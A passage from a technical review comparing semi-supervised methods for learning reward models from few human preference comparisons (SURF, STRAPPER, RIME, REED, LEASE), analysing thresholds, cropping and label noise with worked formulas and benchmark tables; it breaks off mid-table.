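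This rule yields up to 1,441 different cropped pairs from one labelled pair. They overlap heavily, so they are much less useful than 1,441 separately labelled pairs. Every clip contains at least 40 of the 50 steps the teacher saw, but it can leave out the moment that decided the comparison. If a robot arm first touches a window handle in the last ten of those 50 steps, a 45-step clip from the start of the stored segment misses the touch and still carries the label based on it.

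According to the blog notes, one of the paper's reviewers thought the assumption was too strong, and the researchers answered that cropping works well for images. Kang and colleagues agree that SURF's pseudo-labels made better use of the teacher's answers, but they object to requiring consistent labels when two nearly identical segments deserve different ones.

### What a threshold means in reward

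A threshold of 0.99 sounds only slightly stricter than 0.95. In terms of reward, the difference is larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the confidence exceeds τ when the gap between the two total rewards is large enough:

$$|R_A-R_B|>\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Park and colleagues don't convert their thresholds into rewards, but the conversion follows from the formula. The table also shows the average reward lead per step that a 50-step segment needs to meet each threshold, and the strongest training signal that an accepted pair can give the reward model if training uses the pair unaltered.

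| Threshold | Gap in total reward | Average lead per step | Largest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

SURF's reward models give each step a reward between −1 and 1, so one segment can lead another by at most 2 per step. A lead of 0.09 per step, less than a twentieth of that maximum, passes the 0.99 threshold if it persists through the segment.

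This also means that a threshold that works for one segment length may not work for another. With a lead of 0.08 per step, a 50-step pair has a gap of 4.0 and a confidence of 0.982, so it fails a threshold of 0.99. Over 60 steps, the same lead gives a gap of 4.8 and a confidence of 0.992, so the pair passes.

The last column is one minus the threshold, because a label pushes the totals apart with a strength of one minus the probability the model gives it. This is the slope of the loss, where d is the lead of the segment that the label favours:

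$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-d}),\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}=-(1-c)$$

At a threshold of 0.99, an accepted pair contributes at most a thirtieth of the gradient of a labelled pair for which the model gives the right segment a probability of 0.70. The objective averages over the whole unlabelled batch and counts rejected pairs as zero, so a batch four times as large doesn't compensate.

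### Why near-certain pairs might still help

One reviewer asked why samples with almost no loss should improve the final performance so much. According to the blog notes, the researchers replied that high thresholds are well established in semi-supervised learning. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the question, because FixMatch labels a photograph and then trains on a heavily distorted copy of it, so the loss can be large even when confidence in the label is high.

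Cropping has some of the same effect in SURF, because the published algorithm predicts the label before it crops the pair. Suppose again that one segment's predicted reward is higher by 0.08 per step over 60 steps, which gives a confidence of 0.992. If the system crops both segments to 45 steps, the total gap falls from 4.8 to 3.6 and the confidence falls to 0.973. The push toward the label, which is one minus the confidence, rises from 0.008 to 0.027. It can rise much further if the gap comes mainly from a few steps and the crop removes them.

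But cropping can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues also tested pseudo-labels without cropping on Walker-walk, where a two-legged body learns to walk. With 100 labels, this version learned faster than PEBBLE and ended at a clearly higher return. Without cropping, the model trains on exactly the pair it has just labelled, so each model that labels for itself gets a push of no more than 0.01.

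One possible reason is that the labelled pairs also come to push very little, because a neural network can fit 100 comparisons almost perfectly. Adam, the training algorithm Park and colleagues used, also divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so if all the gradients become a hundred times smaller, the steps stay about the same size. Late in a session, 10,000 small pushes spread over everything the robot has done could then matter a good deal. Park and colleagues offer a related explanation, describing the effect as entropy minimisation, a standard idea in semi-supervised learning that favours models that make confident predictions on unlabelled data.

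The ensemble could also produce larger pushes, depending on how its three reward models share the labelling. The paper's formulas describe a single model and don't specify this. If each model labels pairs for itself, the limit of 0.01 holds. But suppose the label comes from the average of their total rewards, and the three models' reward gaps for a pair are 10, 8 and −2. The average gap of 5.3 gives a confidence of 0.995, so the pair passes, and the third model, which had ranked the pair the other way, gets a push of 0.88. If the system averages the three probabilities instead, the confidence is 0.71 and it rejects the pair.

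SURF's advantage over PEBBLE may also come partly from training the reward model longer. Park and colleagues published the commands for running both methods along with their code. A setting called reward_update is 50 for PEBBLE and 1,000 for SURF on Walker-walk, and 10 and 20 on a hammering task. Judging by its name, it controls how many times the reward model updates at each session. If so, and if the 2022 experiments used these commands, SURF trained its reward model up to twenty times as long on Walker-walk, the task used for most of the ablations. The difference would be smaller if training stops once the model fits its labels. Running PEBBLE with the longer setting would show how much of SURF's advantage comes from longer training.

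### Results in 2022

Park and colleagues ran their main tests on nine simulated tasks from two standard collections. Six came from Meta-world, where a robot arm handles objects, for example by opening a window or sweeping a puck into a hole. The other three came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies learn to walk and run. They ran every method five times on each task. For comparison, they also trained agents on the true reward with soft actor–critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm that PEBBLE uses.

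With equal numbers of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on all six arm tasks and matched SAC on four of them. On the Window Open task, SURF matched SAC with 400 labels, while PEBBLE with 400 was far behind. The PEBBLE paper had reported a similar result with 2,500 labels, about six times as many, though in a separate experiment. At the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, going from 2,500 labels to 400 would cut a person's work from two or three hours to about half an hour.

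Other tasks still required a lot of labeling. The hammering task had a budget of 10,000 labels, which would take a person at least eight hours at the same pace. On the walking and running tasks, SURF improved on PEBBLE with budgets of 100 or 1,000 labels.

Park and colleagues then tested the method's components separately, mostly on Walker-walk with 100 labels. Cropping and pseudo-labels each improved PEBBLE on their own, and combining them worked best. The same ordering appeared on Window Open with 400 labels and on the hammering task with 10,000. On Walker-walk, SURF outperformed PEBBLE at every label count tested from 50 to 400, with the largest gains at 50 and 100.

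Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, and 0.95 did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that preference learning may need a higher threshold than image classification because it has only two classes, so chance-level confidence is already 50%, compared with 10% for ten classes. Alternatively, a reward model trained on 100 comparisons may be overconfident, so that many of the extra labels it accepts at 0.95 are wrong. Labelling the same pairs with the scripted teacher could have settled this, but the paper doesn't report label accuracy or coverage, so the evidence for the pseudo-labels is the agent's final performance.

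The loss weight, which they varied from 0.1 to 2, affected performance more than any other setting they tried. They used a weight of 1 throughout the main tests for simplicity, and expected further tuning to help. Increasing the unlabelled batch from four to seven times the size of the labelled one lowered performance slightly, which they attributed to overfitting on the unlabelled pairs. Someone training a robot from human comparisons would have no true return to tune these settings against, and judging each trained robot by eye would use up the human time that the method is meant to save.

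Park and colleagues also compared cropping with two other ways of altering a segment. Multiplying the robot's measurements by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 improved PEBBLE, though less than cropping did. Adding random noise made it worse. Both methods can produce states that the robot could never be in, whereas every cropped clip shows something the robot did. Combining either method with cropping didn't improve on cropping alone. They also varied how far clip lengths could differ from the middle value. Every limit they tested from 2 to 20 steps helped, though 20 did slightly worse than 10.

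In the last set of tests, the agent learned from small colour images instead of measurements, using DrQ-v2, an algorithm designed for images. SURF again beat PEBBLE. On Walker-walk, with only 200 labels, it came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward. However, the settings had changed, and the unlabelled batch was now the same size as the labelled one. On every task except the running one, the weight of the pseudo-labels fell from 1 to 0.1, and the crops became narrower. No version was tested without pseudo-labels, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to these results.

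### Later tests with a perfect teacher

SURF has since become a common baseline for new methods. Comparisons between a new method and SURF deserve some caution, since researchers usually put more work into tuning their own method than its competitors. A comparison between SURF and PEBBLE is more informative when both are baselines, because the researchers have no obvious reason to favour either.

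Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, ran both methods on three Meta-world tasks and three DeepMind Control Suite tasks, with five runs per task and a scripted teacher that made no errors. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of the score SAC gets with the true reward. MRN is another method for learning from few comparisons, and STAR is their own.

| Method | DeepMind Control | Meta-world | Average |
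|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 55.0% | 30.9% | 43.0% |
| PEBBLE | 70.4% | 35.8% | 53.1% |
| MRN | 78.1% | 61.4% | 69.8% |
| STAR | 88.1% | 100% | 94.1% |

SURF came last on both sets of tasks, even though it is PEBBLE plus additions that had improved results on every task in 2022. Some label budgets were smaller this time, including Window Open's, which was 100 labels where Park and colleagues used 400. The poor Meta-world score therefore doesn't contradict their result on that task. SURF's last place on the walking and running tasks is harder to explain, because those budgets were between 100 and 1,000 labels, as in 2022, and SURF had shown its largest gains when labels were scarce.

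The settings are one possible cause. Bai and colleagues used the public SURF code but gave every method the same shared settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. If those included the amount of reward-model training, SURF would have lost an advantage it had under its own commands. Chance could also be the cause, because five runs per task can vary widely and the averages have no error margins. At the least, the improvement over PEBBLE depends on conditions that the 2022 paper didn't identify.

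STAR itself works against the kind of confidence that pseudo-labels encourage. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two totals grows, so training never stops pushing them apart. Bai and colleagues soften each label. In place of 1 and 0, the targets become 1 − ε and ε, where ε is a small number. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap:

$$R_A-R_B=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

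For ε = 0.01, this gap between the totals is 4.6, the same gap at which SURF starts to accept pairs with a threshold of 0.99. Above 4.6, SURF widens the gap while STAR narrows it.

When Bai and colleagues removed label softening from STAR, the return on the running task fell from 713.5 to 609.2 and the success rate on Window Open fell from 65% to 50%. Tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε, which suggests that overconfidence is worst when labels are scarce. This fits SURF's poor scores, but it isn't direct evidence about pseudo-labels, because the softened labels came from the teacher. Bai and colleagues also found that the SURF agent overestimated its future reward by 32% on the running task, compared with 25% for MRN and 7% for STAR. They didn't give a figure for PEBBLE, so it's hard to tell how much pseudo-labels contributed to SURF's overestimate.

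Another way to use a limited budget is to collect more informative feedback. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replaced comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method, R4, takes one segment from each rating class, ranks the segments by predicted total reward, and trains the reward model to make that ranking match the ratings. In tests with simulated feedback on six walking, running and standing tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on three tasks and reached a higher final return on four tasks.

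In the test of R4 against SURF, one rating counted as one comparison. Since a comparison requires watching two segments, a person would have watched twice as many for SURF as for R4. But the simulated ratings came from thresholds on the true return, so each one showed roughly how good a segment was in absolute terms, which a comparison can't show. The experiment therefore shows that asking for more informative feedback can help more than adding pseudo-labels for extra pairs, but it is weaker evidence about how good the pseudo-labels are.

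Kharyal and colleagues also had eight people rate segments, but used those ratings only to compare R4 with an older rating method. None of these papers, including the one from 2022, trained SURF on comparisons made by people.

### Later tests with a teacher that makes mistakes

People's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) uses scripted teachers whose errors depend on what is in the segments. One errs more often when two segments look alike. Another errs when the robot applies much more force to its joints in one segment than in the other. A third gives wrong answers on the pairs whose predicted rewards are closest, and others combine these error patterns. The share of wrong labels ranged from 10% to 40%.

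SURF was compared with three related methods, PEBBLE, RUNE and RIME. RUNE encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree. RIME, which is designed for faulty labels, accepts a label that roughly agrees with the reward model's prediction and reverses some of those that clearly don't. A reversed label is in effect a pseudo-label on a pair that the teacher has already judged.

SURF often did worst of the four, and RUNE was the most stable. RIME was the only one built to handle errors, but it failed to come first in 94% of cases on the running task and in more than half on two walking tasks. SURF and RIME both use the reward model's own predictions to decide what to train on, so if wrong labels have already distorted the model, those predictions can't be trusted to find the errors.

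Li and colleagues suggest that SURF amplifies the teacher's errors because a wrong label distorts the reward model, which then mislabels similar pairs from the buffer and trains on them. This is plausible, but the relative strength of correct labels and pseudo-labels in training counts against it as a full explanation. If wrong labels have made the model 99% sure of the wrong answer on some kind of pair, a correct label from the teacher pushes against the error with a strength of 0.99. Each pseudo-label that supports the error pushes with a strength of at most 0.01, unless cropping or the ensemble makes it larger. A few correct labels should therefore outweigh many pseudo-labels.

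SURF's cropping can also make errors worse, because it turns each wrong label into hundreds of wrong examples. If Li and colleagues kept the published settings, longer training also gave the reward model more time to memorise wrong labels. They didn't test SURF without pseudo-labels, so their results don't show whether the pseudo-labels caused the problem. SURF also did worse than PEBBLE in Bai and colleagues' experiments, where the teacher made no mistakes, so amplified teacher errors can't account for all of SURF's poor results.

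## When nearly identical segments deserve opposite labels

Cropping gives a slightly altered copy of a pair the same label as the original. Kang and colleagues object that one bad step can make a person reject a whole segment, so two nearly identical segments can deserve opposite labels. They call this the *similarity trap* and designed STRAPPER, another pseudo-labelling method built on PEBBLE, to deal with it.

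Their example is a self-driving car. In one segment the car drives smoothly and straight. In another it drives the same way but hits a pedestrian at one step. In a third it weaves but hits nobody. A person would rank the smooth drive first, the weaving drive second, and the drive that hits the pedestrian last.

Cropping could go wrong here. Suppose, using made-up rewards, that each segment lasts 50 steps, a step of smooth driving earns 0.1, a step of weaving earns 0.04, and the step with the collision earns −10.

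| Segment | Total over 50 steps | Total over the first 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, no collision | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Weaving, no collision | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Smooth, collision near the end | −5.1 | 4.5 |

The person preferred the weaving drive to the one with the collision. A crop that removes the last five steps also removes the collision, but the pair keeps its label. A reward model that had learned exactly these rewards would give that label a probability of 0.06, and training would push it towards preferring weaving with a strength of 0.94. SURF's crops keep at least 40 of the 50 steps the teacher saw, so this can happen only if the collision falls in the first or last ten steps.

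SURF's reward models also limit each step's reward to between −1 and 1, so they can't give a collision a penalty of 10. If the collision affects only one step, such a model can rank the collision drive below the weaving one only if smooth driving leads weaving by less than about 0.04 per step. Over 50 steps, that lead gives the model at most 89% confidence that an ordinary smooth drive beats weaving. A model that reaches 99% on the ordinary pair must therefore rank the drive that hits the pedestrian above the weaving one, unless the collision also lowers the reward of later steps.

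### The separation assumption

Consistency regularisation works only if few altered copies belong to a different class from the original. Wei, Shen and colleagues, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2021), called this *separation*. Let B(x) be the set of all examples within a small distance of some altered copy of x. Separation requires that

$$\Pr_x\bigl[\text{some } x'\in B(x)\text{ has a different true label from }x\bigr]\le\mu$$

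for a very small μ. If the examples within each class also lie close enough together, self-training provably corrects many of its own wrong pseudo-labels.

For preferences, x is a pair of segments. Kang and colleagues argue that separation fails because replacing the smooth drive with its near-copy leaves the pair almost unchanged but reverses the label. They add that a segment contains far fewer numbers than an image, so a small change is more likely to matter. They don't measure how often this happens, though they could have used a scripted teacher to relabel the altered pairs and counted the reversals.

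Separation also fails in more ordinary cases. If two segments are drawn at random from the same buffer, the difference between their true total rewards is more likely to be near zero than near any other value. The correct label changes at zero, so many pairs lie close to the boundary. In image classification, by contrast, few photographs lie halfway between a cat and a lorry. A wrong label on a near tie usually does little harm, because both segments are about equally good. The reversals in the driving example are probably much rarer, but each one matters far more.

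### Training with a peer term

STRAPPER uses the usual self-training cycle, in which a labeller reward model labels pairs for a student reward model, which then replaces it. The labeller takes slightly altered copies of the segments as input, and its predicted probabilities become the pseudo-labels, so a pseudo-label can be 0.8 instead of 1. The student trains on the original segments with both the teacher's labels and the pseudo-labels. Its loss subtracts a *peer term*, which penalises the student for fitting labels taken from unrelated pairs.

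With x for a pair, ỹ for its label and ỹ′ for the label of another pair drawn independently, the student's loss is:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(x,\tilde y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(x,\tilde y')\bigr]$$

A label from an unrelated pair carries no information about x. A model that hedges on every pair fits such labels fairly well, so the subtraction makes hedging unattractive. Kang and colleagues cite a theorem that the best solution gives one of the two segments a probability of zero. The algebra shows why. Let d be the gap R_A − R_B, and write the cross-entropy loss as log(1 + eᵈ) − ỹd. The logarithm appears in both terms of L and cancels, which leaves

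$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde y-\bar y)\,d\bigr]$$

where ȳ is the average label, about 0.5 if the order of the segments is random. Ordinary training on a pseudo-label of 0.6 stops when the model also predicts 0.6. With the peer term, the same label keeps pushing the gap wider with a strength of 0.1, and only the limits on the reward model's output stop it.

This helps when the labeller leans slightly towards the right answer. In the driving example, an uncertain labeller might give the smooth drive without a collision only a 52% chance of beating the one with a collision, and the peer term would turn that into near-certainty. But if the labeller gives 48%, the student becomes nearly certain of the wrong answer, and that student then labels the next round of pairs.

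The peer term also makes a correct human label less effective against a pseudo-label that supports a confident error. Under SURF's loss, the human label easily outweighs the pseudo-label. Under the peer loss, the human label pushes with a strength of 0.5 and a pseudo-label that assigns 99% probability to the wrong answer pushes with 0.49, so a single pseudo-label nearly cancels the human label.

Liu and Guo (2020) designed this kind of loss in *Peer Loss Functions* for labels that are wrong at random. Random flips shrink every ỹ − ȳ by the same factor, so on average they weaken the push without changing its direction. Kang and colleagues argue that the similarity trap's errors are of this kind because they come from training and so don't depend on the data. That is hard to reconcile with their own description of the trap, in which the errors fall on pairs that look alike.

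### Results on walking and arm tasks

Kang and colleagues ran experiments on two walking tasks and four robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher. In the first test, which used four of these tasks, they added four semi-supervised methods to PEBBLE: plain pseudo-labelling and three that use consistency regularisation, including FixMatch. The budgets for the four tasks were 100, 1,000, 400 and 2,000 labels. On the walking tasks, all four methods improved on PEBBLE, and the three with consistency regularisation did at least as well as plain pseudo-labelling. On the arm tasks, those three did poorly.

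Kang and colleagues blame the fact that nearly identical segments can deserve opposite labels, since handling objects requires precision and a small difference can make an attempt fail. However, these methods altered segments only by multiplying the robot's measurements by a random number between 0.995 and 1.005. Unlike cropping, this can't remove the step that made an attempt fail. It might move a gripper far enough to miss a handle, but nobody checked whether the scripted teacher would have changed its label.

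In the main comparison, STRAPPER matched or beat SURF on the arm tasks, with budgets from 400 to 10,000 labels. On the walking tasks, adding the peer term lowered performance. Kang and colleagues suggest that small differences between segments rarely cause failure there and that the peer term reduced exploration. They ran each method three times and reported learning curves without a table of scores, so small differences between methods are hard to judge. Their rule for drawing unlabelled pairs was also the reverse of SURF's, with a hundred per labelled pair when the budget was 1,000 or more and ten when it was smaller.

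Another experiment on Walker-walk used a teacher with several kinds of faults. PEBBLE performed much worse as the faults grew, and the other semi-supervised methods remained unstable, while STRAPPER performed better and varied less. On this task, having fewer labels seemed to affect PEBBLE more than having worse ones.

These results are weak evidence against cropping. Cropping had improved PEBBLE on Window Open, an arm task of the kind where Kang and colleagues expect the trap to be common, and they used cropping in STRAPPER themselves. The benchmarks also have no equivalent of the pedestrian. On the walking tasks, the true reward for a step lies between 0 and 1, so one step can't outweigh the other 49. Cropping is therefore reasonable where rewards accumulate gradually. The driving example is a good reason not to crop where a single event can decide a comparison, though STRAPPER's experiments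 don't test that case.

### Filtering and flipping suspect labels

Wrong labels can also come from the teacher. Lee and colleagues wrote faulty scripted teachers for B-Pref, including a short-sighted one that weights each step 10% less than the next. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps then carry 65% of the weight, and one of SURF's more extreme crops could remove all ten.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tried to find the wrong labels and remove them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label that the model finds very surprising is probably wrong. RIME measures surprise by the label's loss. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives it a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for a wrong one. A wrong label's loss is therefore at least

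$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\log\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

If the loss on correct labels is at most ρ = 0.5, the model gives correct labels a probability of at least 0.61 and wrong ones at most 0.39. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it trusted at the last update. It also adds a tolerance that shrinks during training, so that it doesn't reject correct labels just because the robot has started doing something new. It discards labels whose loss is above the threshold, but reverses those with a loss above 6.9. A loss of 6.9 means the model gives the opposite label a probability of 99.9%, which matches SURF's strictest threshold.

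A new reward model can't be used to identify surprising labels, so RIME first trains it to predict PEBBLE's exploration bonus. This also avoids a drop in performance when the agent switches from exploring to learning from comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the scripted teacher's answers and ran each method ten times. The table shows results averaged over five error rates. Results are returns for the walking and running tasks and success rates for the arm tasks.

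| Method | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Quadruped-walk | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| RIME | 838 | 602 | 416 | 86% | 52% | 42% |

SURF did worse than PEBBLE on every task, but so did RUNE and MRN, which don't use pseudo-labels. Methods that get more out of each label may lose more performance when the label is wrong. But on Walker-walk, SURF scored far below RUNE and MRN, which scored 584 and 537.

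RIME still needed many labels. At a 30% error rate, its success rate on Button Press was 39% with 10,000 labels and 80% with 20,000. In the main tests, the hammering task at the same error rate used 80,000 labels, which would take a person at least 65 hours at three seconds per label.

Each part of RIME improved the results at this error rate. On Walker-walk, the return fell from 741 to 457 without the early training, to 492 without the filter, and to 693 when RIME discarded the most surprising labels instead of reversing them. On Button Press, reversing them raised the success rate from 51% to 80%. This gain is surprising because a reversed label pushes the model that reversed it by at most 0.001. It could be due to chance, since there were five runs and the results varied widely.

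Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Using RIME and 100 of their labels, the robot learned to do several in a row, and RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a hand-written reward, and Cheng and colleagues count these as errors. But Merk and colleagues' drone designer disagreed with their own formula on 39% of pairs, so some of the students' answers counted as errors may have been reasonable judgements that the hand-written reward missed.

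If a filter checks labels only against the reward model's own predictions, it can't distinguish a label that corrects the model from a mistaken one. In the similarity trap, suppose the model has learned that smooth driving is good but hasn't yet learned about collisions. It gives the smooth drive that hits the pedestrian a total of 5.0 and the weaving one 2.0. The model then gives the correct human label a probability of only 0.05, and RIME could discard it as an error. If the gap were above 6.9 instead of 3.0, RIME would reverse the label and train the model to prefer the drive that hits the pedestrian.

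### Errors that follow a pattern

Filters work worst when the errors fall where the model's predictions are already uncertain. Li and colleagues tested RIME with a teacher that mislabeled the pairs with the closest predicted rewards. On the running task with 40% errors, the return was 2, compared with 309 when the same share of errors fell at random. Combining this pattern with another, such as errors on similar-looking segments, was often even harder.

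In some tests, errors on similar segments did less damage on their own than random errors did. On Walker-walk with 40% errors, RIME's return was 360 when the errors fell mainly on segments with similar measurements, and 120 when they fell at random. Li and colleagues explain that similar segments usually earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. This supports the view that most near-identical pairs are harmless near ties. The pattern did not hold on a four-legged walking task with 10% errors, where the return was 443 for errors on similar segments and 575 for random ones, although both varied widely between runs.

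Labels from vision-language models show the same effect. The smallest model that Li and colleagues tried, with 7 billion parameters, mislabeled 46% of the image pairs in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Most of its mistakes were on images that looked alike. The agent still learned the task, with a return of −201 (closer to zero is better), compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped at random at the same error rate. In a harder task, in which a robot arm has to move a ball into a goal, even the 72-billion-parameter model was wrong 30% of the time, and no agent learned the task.

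*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each on labels selected by another. The 60% of a batch with the lowest loss under one model becomes training data for the next model in a ring. On the hammering task with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were right. At that rate, out of 1,000 labels, the filter would keep about 480 right ones and 120 wrong ones, and discard about 120 right ones and 280 wrong ones. Training each model on its own selections did worse than this exchange but better than PEBBLE.

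The filter wasn't enough by itself. On Button Press with 40% errors, PEBBLE failed completely, exchanging labels raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one expert demonstration raised it to about 90%. Huang and colleagues gave PEBBLE and RIME the same demonstrations on all three tasks, and TREND still did better. With labels from the vision-language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was wrong on 36% of pairs, TREND opened a drawer about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong and TREND struggled too, since labels that are right only half the time carry no information about which segment is better.

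Collecting more labels can also reduce the effect of errors. Aouad and colleagues used Bradley–Terry probabilities to label 300,000 pairs of language-model responses, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The performance of their reward models still followed the predicted trend, though slightly less closely. They suspect that the errors average out only with more comparisons, so this would help little when only a few hundred can be collected.

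### Learning from unlabelled behaviour without pseudo-labels

The replay buffer can improve a reward model even if nobody guesses which segments people would prefer. Every stored step also records what happened next. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, used this in a 2023 method called REED. A network turns each state and action into an internal representation and learns to predict the representation of the next state. A single linear layer then turns the first representation into a reward, using only the pairs that the teacher has compared. One version minimises

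$$L=-\cos(\hat z_{t+1},\,z_{t+1})$$

where ẑ is the prediction for the next state, z is the representation computed from the state that actually followed, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. Another version, called contrastive, trains the network to pick out the true next state from a set of candidates.

REED doesn't assume that similar segments deserve the same label. In the driving example, steering slightly left or slightly right may look almost the same, but if only one leads to a collision, the next states differ, which encourages the network to represent the two actions differently. A few human labels could then teach the reward model to avoid the collision. Metcalf and colleagues didn't test this kind of task, but they did compare REED with SURF.

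Each method ran ten times with a perfect scripted teacher. The scores below are returns averaged over all of training, so they favour methods that learn quickly. A score of 1 means the method performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED (contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
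| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

REED scored higher than SURF in six of the ten cases, including five of the six walking and running cases. The two were close in the four arm cases, with SURF slightly ahead in three. Metcalf and colleagues say REED gained less there because the stored observations are so similar, which leaves less to learn from predicting the next one. The cosine version failed completely on the arm tasks because it learned the same representation for every state.

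The table is also good evidence for SURF, which beat PEBBLE in nine of the ten cases, and neither was the method Metcalf and colleagues proposed. Bai and colleagues found SURF worse than PEBBLE, but they gave every method the same settings, while Metcalf and colleagues used SURF's published ones. This difference seems a likely reason for the disagreement. SURF's advantage shrinks when the teacher is imperfect. Averaged over four kinds of teacher, two of which gave wrong answers, SURF scored 0.54, PEBBLE 0.53 and contrastive REED 0.68.

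Pseudo-labels and dynamics prediction use the same buffer in different ways. Metcalf and colleagues say the two can be combined, but they didn't test this. REED takes extra computing time, and harder tasks still require thousands of labels.

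## Offline datasets: simulated rollouts, ensemble agreement and matching by similarity

SURF, STRAPPER and RIME work while the agent is still acting and the teacher is still answering. In the *offline* setting, researchers have only a log of past behaviour, with states and actions but no rewards, and a few comparisons between segments. They train a reward model on the comparisons, use it to give every step in the log a reward, and train a policy on the labelled log, without running the policy until training is over. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, suggest using this approach for powered exoskeletons, since wearers tire during long training sessions and learning by trial and error could be dangerous.

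In offline training, nobody can correct the policy when it finds an odd way to earn reward, so algorithms keep it close to the logged behaviour. *Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log, and *Implicit Q-Learning* (IQL) avoids estimating the value of actions outside it. Staying close to the log protects the policy from a bad reward model but also makes it hard to notice that the model is bad.

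*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested IQL with every reward in the log set to zero. On a log of a two-legged walker, half of it recorded from an expert, the policy scored 100.7, compared with 109.9 when trained on the true rewards. A random policy scores 0 on this scale and an expert scores 100. On a similar log of a one-legged hopper, the policy scored 53.6 with zero rewards and 104.5 with the true ones. A high score is therefore little evidence that a learned reward is good unless the same algorithm scores clearly lower with zero rewards.

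### Labelling simulated segments

LEASE makes new segments with a learned simulator. It trains seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the best five. It also trains three reward models on the labelled pairs. While the policy is learning, LEASE regularly runs it in the simulator and stores the resulting segments in pairs. When the store is full, the reward models label the pairs, a filter discards the doubtful ones, and the reward models train on the remaining pairs and the ones the teacher labelled. The policy trains on the log.

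The filter applies two tests. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the probabilities that the three reward models give to the favoured segment, and p̄ for their mean, a pair passes if

$$\bar p>\kappa_p\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}(p_k-\bar p)^2}<\kappa_\tau$$

Liu and colleagues set the confidence threshold κ_p to 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.95 for tasks with a robot hand. They set the limit on the spread, κ_τ, to 0.05 with CQL and 0.08 with IQL.

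Suppose the three models give a segment 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60. The mean is 0.857, which just passes the 0.85 threshold even though one model's output is close to 0.5. The standard deviation is 0.18, more than twice the looser limit, so the filter rejects the pair. On a hand task the pair would fail the confidence test too. The paper's formula uses the standard deviation, but its text calls it a variance. The variance here is 0.033, so the pair would pass both tests on a walking task if the limit applied to the variance.

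The spread test matters much less when the confidence threshold is high. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so three models with a given mean disagree most when two of them are certain:

$$\text{largest possible spread}=\sqrt{2}\,(1-\bar p)$$

The largest possible spread is 0.21 for a mean of 0.85, but only 0.071 for a mean of 0.95. On the hand tasks with IQL, where the limit is 0.08, the spread test therefore can't reject any pair that passes the confidence test, or can reject almost none if the code divides by two instead of three. With CQL, it can reject only pairs whose mean is between 0.95 and about 0.965.

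### Results with 100 labels

The comparisons came from Uni-RLHF, a public benchmark from 2024 whose offline baseline uses 2,000 labelled pairs. It offers labels from crowdworkers and labels computed from the true reward. Liu and colleagues took the first 100 pairs. They used the crowdworkers' labels for three simulated bodies that walk, hop or run, and the computed labels for a simulated hand that handles a pen, opens a door or hammers. The two groups differ in both the task and the kind of label, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

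Each task had two logs, and each method ran three times per log. The table compares LEASE with a version without simulated pairs and with the published scores of the 2,000-label baseline. The averages are calculated from the individual log scores because two of the paper's printed averages are slightly wrong.

| Tasks | Policy learner | 100 labels | LEASE, 100 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
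| Walking and running | CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
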